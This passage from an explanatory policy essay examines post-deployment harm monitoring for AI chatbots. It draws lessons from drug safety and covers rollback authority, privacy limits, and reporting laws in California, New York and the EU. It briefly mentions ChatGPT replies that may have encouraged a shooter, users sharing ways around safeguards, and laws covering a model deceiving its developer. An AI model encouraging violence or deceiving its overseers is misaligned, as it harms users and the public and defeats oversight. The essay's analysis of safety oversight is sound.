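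OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in an open letter in April for the failure to alert the police. The Next Web (2026) noted that all of OpenAI's changes were voluntary and that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they identify. Some experts quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* are wary of such a law. The law professor Michael Geist compares it to asking Google to monitor emails and report on them, and the sociologist Mike Zajko warns that compulsory reporting would worsen concerns about surveillance.

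The lawsuits raise a separate question about ChatGPT's replies. On December 3, 2026, a US judge ordered the release of the shooter's chats, with limited redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge said a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. If the replies encouraged violence, the case also belongs under the second trigger, and OpenAI would need to search for other users who received similar replies.

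### Who can stop a model, and what to publish

The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that the company began rewriting in August 2026 has a group of company leaders recommend safeguards for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process suits decisions that can take weeks, but when a fault appears on a Saturday, someone on duty needs the authority to stop the rollout or roll back the model without asking for approval. Resuming deployment is less urgent, and the conflict of interest described earlier is a good reason to require approval from someone who isn't responsible for the product's growth.

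Rolling back also has drawbacks. The old version may have faults that the new one fixed, and some users become attached to a particular model. The company should therefore check before each release that the old version is still safe to return to.

Outsiders can check some of this work. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models, data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments as checking whether models behave as intended and whether the safeguards work. None of the assignments it describes involves counting harm among users.

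Published counts are useful only with denominators. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. The number could reflect more threats, more users, a better detector or the lower threshold. To tell which, readers would need the numbers of active users, flagged accounts, and accounts reviewed by staff, for that quarter and earlier ones. It would also help to know how many referrals the police found credible. The company could include these figures in its first Community Safety Report, which it plans to publish in early 2027 and then update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

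### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Much of this plan comes from drug and vaccine safety, but AI models differ from drugs in four ways that affect which methods work.

**Models change often.** A vaccine keeps its formula for years, while OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year. Each update is a new product that nobody has used yet, so the count starts again. Testing each version also adds another chance of a false alarm. Harms that develop over months are hard to attribute to one version, because the user may have talked to two or three.

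Frequent change also makes it easier to test whether a new version is causing harm. Unlike a vaccine dose, an update can be reversed, so a developer can return a random half of its users to the previous version and see whether the harm becomes less common in that half than in the other half. This is dechallenge applied to a population, and it gives much better evidence of cause than stopping a drug in one patient.

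**Misuse is deliberate.** Unlike a virus, people who want a model to help with an attack share methods that work. One popular post can produce a thousand cases in a day, so the Poisson formula fails, and last month's rate is a poor guide to next month's. The rule of three also fails, because finding no cases among ordinary users is weak evidence about people who are trying to get around the model's safeguards. Case review and the third trigger still work. For the most dangerous requests, the company has to limit what the model may do, whatever the rate of misuse.

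**Users share the same failure.** Patients differ, so a drug usually harms only a few of those who take it. A fault in a model is present in every copy at once. This makes harm spread faster, but it also makes one good case much more informative. Engineers can send the same conversation to the model a thousand times, vary the wording, and measure how often the harmful reply returns. If it appears in 300 of 1,000 attempts, nobody needs to wait for more reports to know that the model has a fault. (Whether the fault has hurt anyone is a separate question, and replaying the conversation cannot answer it.)

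AI developers have detailed logs of conversations but usually don't know what happened to users' health afterward. Drug regulators, by contrast, have hospital diagnoses but seldom know exactly how a patient took a drug. Developers can use staged releases, sequential tests and hand review to monitor harmful replies and risky conversations, because these appear in the logs. An observed-to-expected analysis of deaths or hospital admissions would require linking the logs to medical records.

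Privacy limits how much a company can read or link those logs. In May 2026, Canadian privacy regulators concluded that OpenAI had failed to get valid consent for some of its uses of personal information, including conversations with ChatGPT. Mondaq's *Canada's OpenAI Findings* adds that the regulators did not consider such models inherently incompatible with privacy law. The investigation covered both the development and operation of ChatGPT but focused on the use of web data and conversations to train and improve models, so it may not settle what a company can read to monitor harm. It does suggest that companies should tell users clearly if they use conversations for that purpose.

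Some safeguards are easy to adopt. Reviewers can work from transcripts without names, and a hospital or public agency could do the linking and return only totals to the company. Deleting old logs is a harder choice because it protects users but destroys evidence. The family of Mathias Habib sued about six months after his death, and a company that deleted all logs after 30 days could not have checked its model's replies to him.

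Privacy law can also force disclosure. In September 2026, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation prompted by the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The investigation covers whether ChatGPT's responses could influence behaviour. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has asked a court to review the order.

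### What the law requires

Laws in California and the European Union now require some AI companies to report incidents, and a New York law will do so from January 1, 2027. The reporting deadlines are short, but the laws' definitions of an incident leave out many of the harms discussed here.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
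| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents at large frontier developers | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive incidents | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| California SB 243, companion chatbots | Number of referrals to crisis services | Yearly | July 1, 2027 |

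SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers loss of control or theft of a model that leads to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate incidents, they would probably not meet the definition.

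The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

The European rules are closer to drug safety rules because a single death can count as a serious incident. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

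The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as recruitment and medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for these systems to the two dates in the table. The reporting deadlines apply only to high-risk systems, so they have little effect until then.

A duty to report deaths works only if someone connects a death to the model. When a user dies, the conversation log usually just stops, so a company that does not search for these deaths will have few to report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses one process for the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in the EU's, but chatbot-related suicides fit poorly into either category.

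Companion-chatbot laws address that gap more directly. SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators in California to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A New York law has required a similar procedure since November 5, 2025, but does not require regular reports. California operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but they do not have to report the number of users, so the figure will be hard to interpret, like OpenAI's count of police referrals.

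### Proposals for independent reporting

Several researchers want a public system that collects reports of harm from every AI company, as VAERS does for vaccines. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that regulators know far less than companies about how models behave after release. They propose requiring companies to report a short list of narrowly defined, severe events and letting anyone report lesser harms. A government body would set deadlines, decide who sees the reports, and use penalties or legal protections to encourage honest reporting.

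They limit the compulsory part because a broad or vague duty could backfire. Companies might report as little as possible, or send so many poor reports that staff could not find the important ones. But a narrow duty can miss incidents. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) attribute part of the undercount of AI incidents to high legal thresholds in both SB 53 and the EU Act. They also want outside bodies to monitor models after release, arguing that companies can't evaluate themselves reliably because they profit from releasing a model.

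Williams and Scurrell support their case with the number of recorded incidents, which rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They take the rise as a sign that AI is spreading faster than the capacity to check it. But the counts are not adjusted for how much AI was used. If use grew by more than 55 percent in 2025, recorded incidents per use fell that year.

Cost is another objection. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, and that most state legislatures have no technical advisers of their own. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a brief by three of the same researchers, argues that a system could start small and grow through partnerships, without a new agency or massive spending. That is plausible for collecting reports, but investigating them takes clinicians and engineers. Even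 a short list can create a lot of work, as the FDA's review of 96 child deaths shows.

A reporting system would also have the faults of spontaneous reports described earlier, and companies that encouraged reporting would look worse than those that discouraged it. The legal protections matter because companies may fear that lawyers will use their reports against them.

These objections apply more to ranking companies by their reports than to collecting the reports. VAERS detected the RotaShield problem with 15 reports, even though that number was no higher than expected. A system for AI could be better than VAERS in one respect, because developers know how many people used each version each week. If the law required them to file those numbers with their incident reports, regulators could calculate rates from the start.
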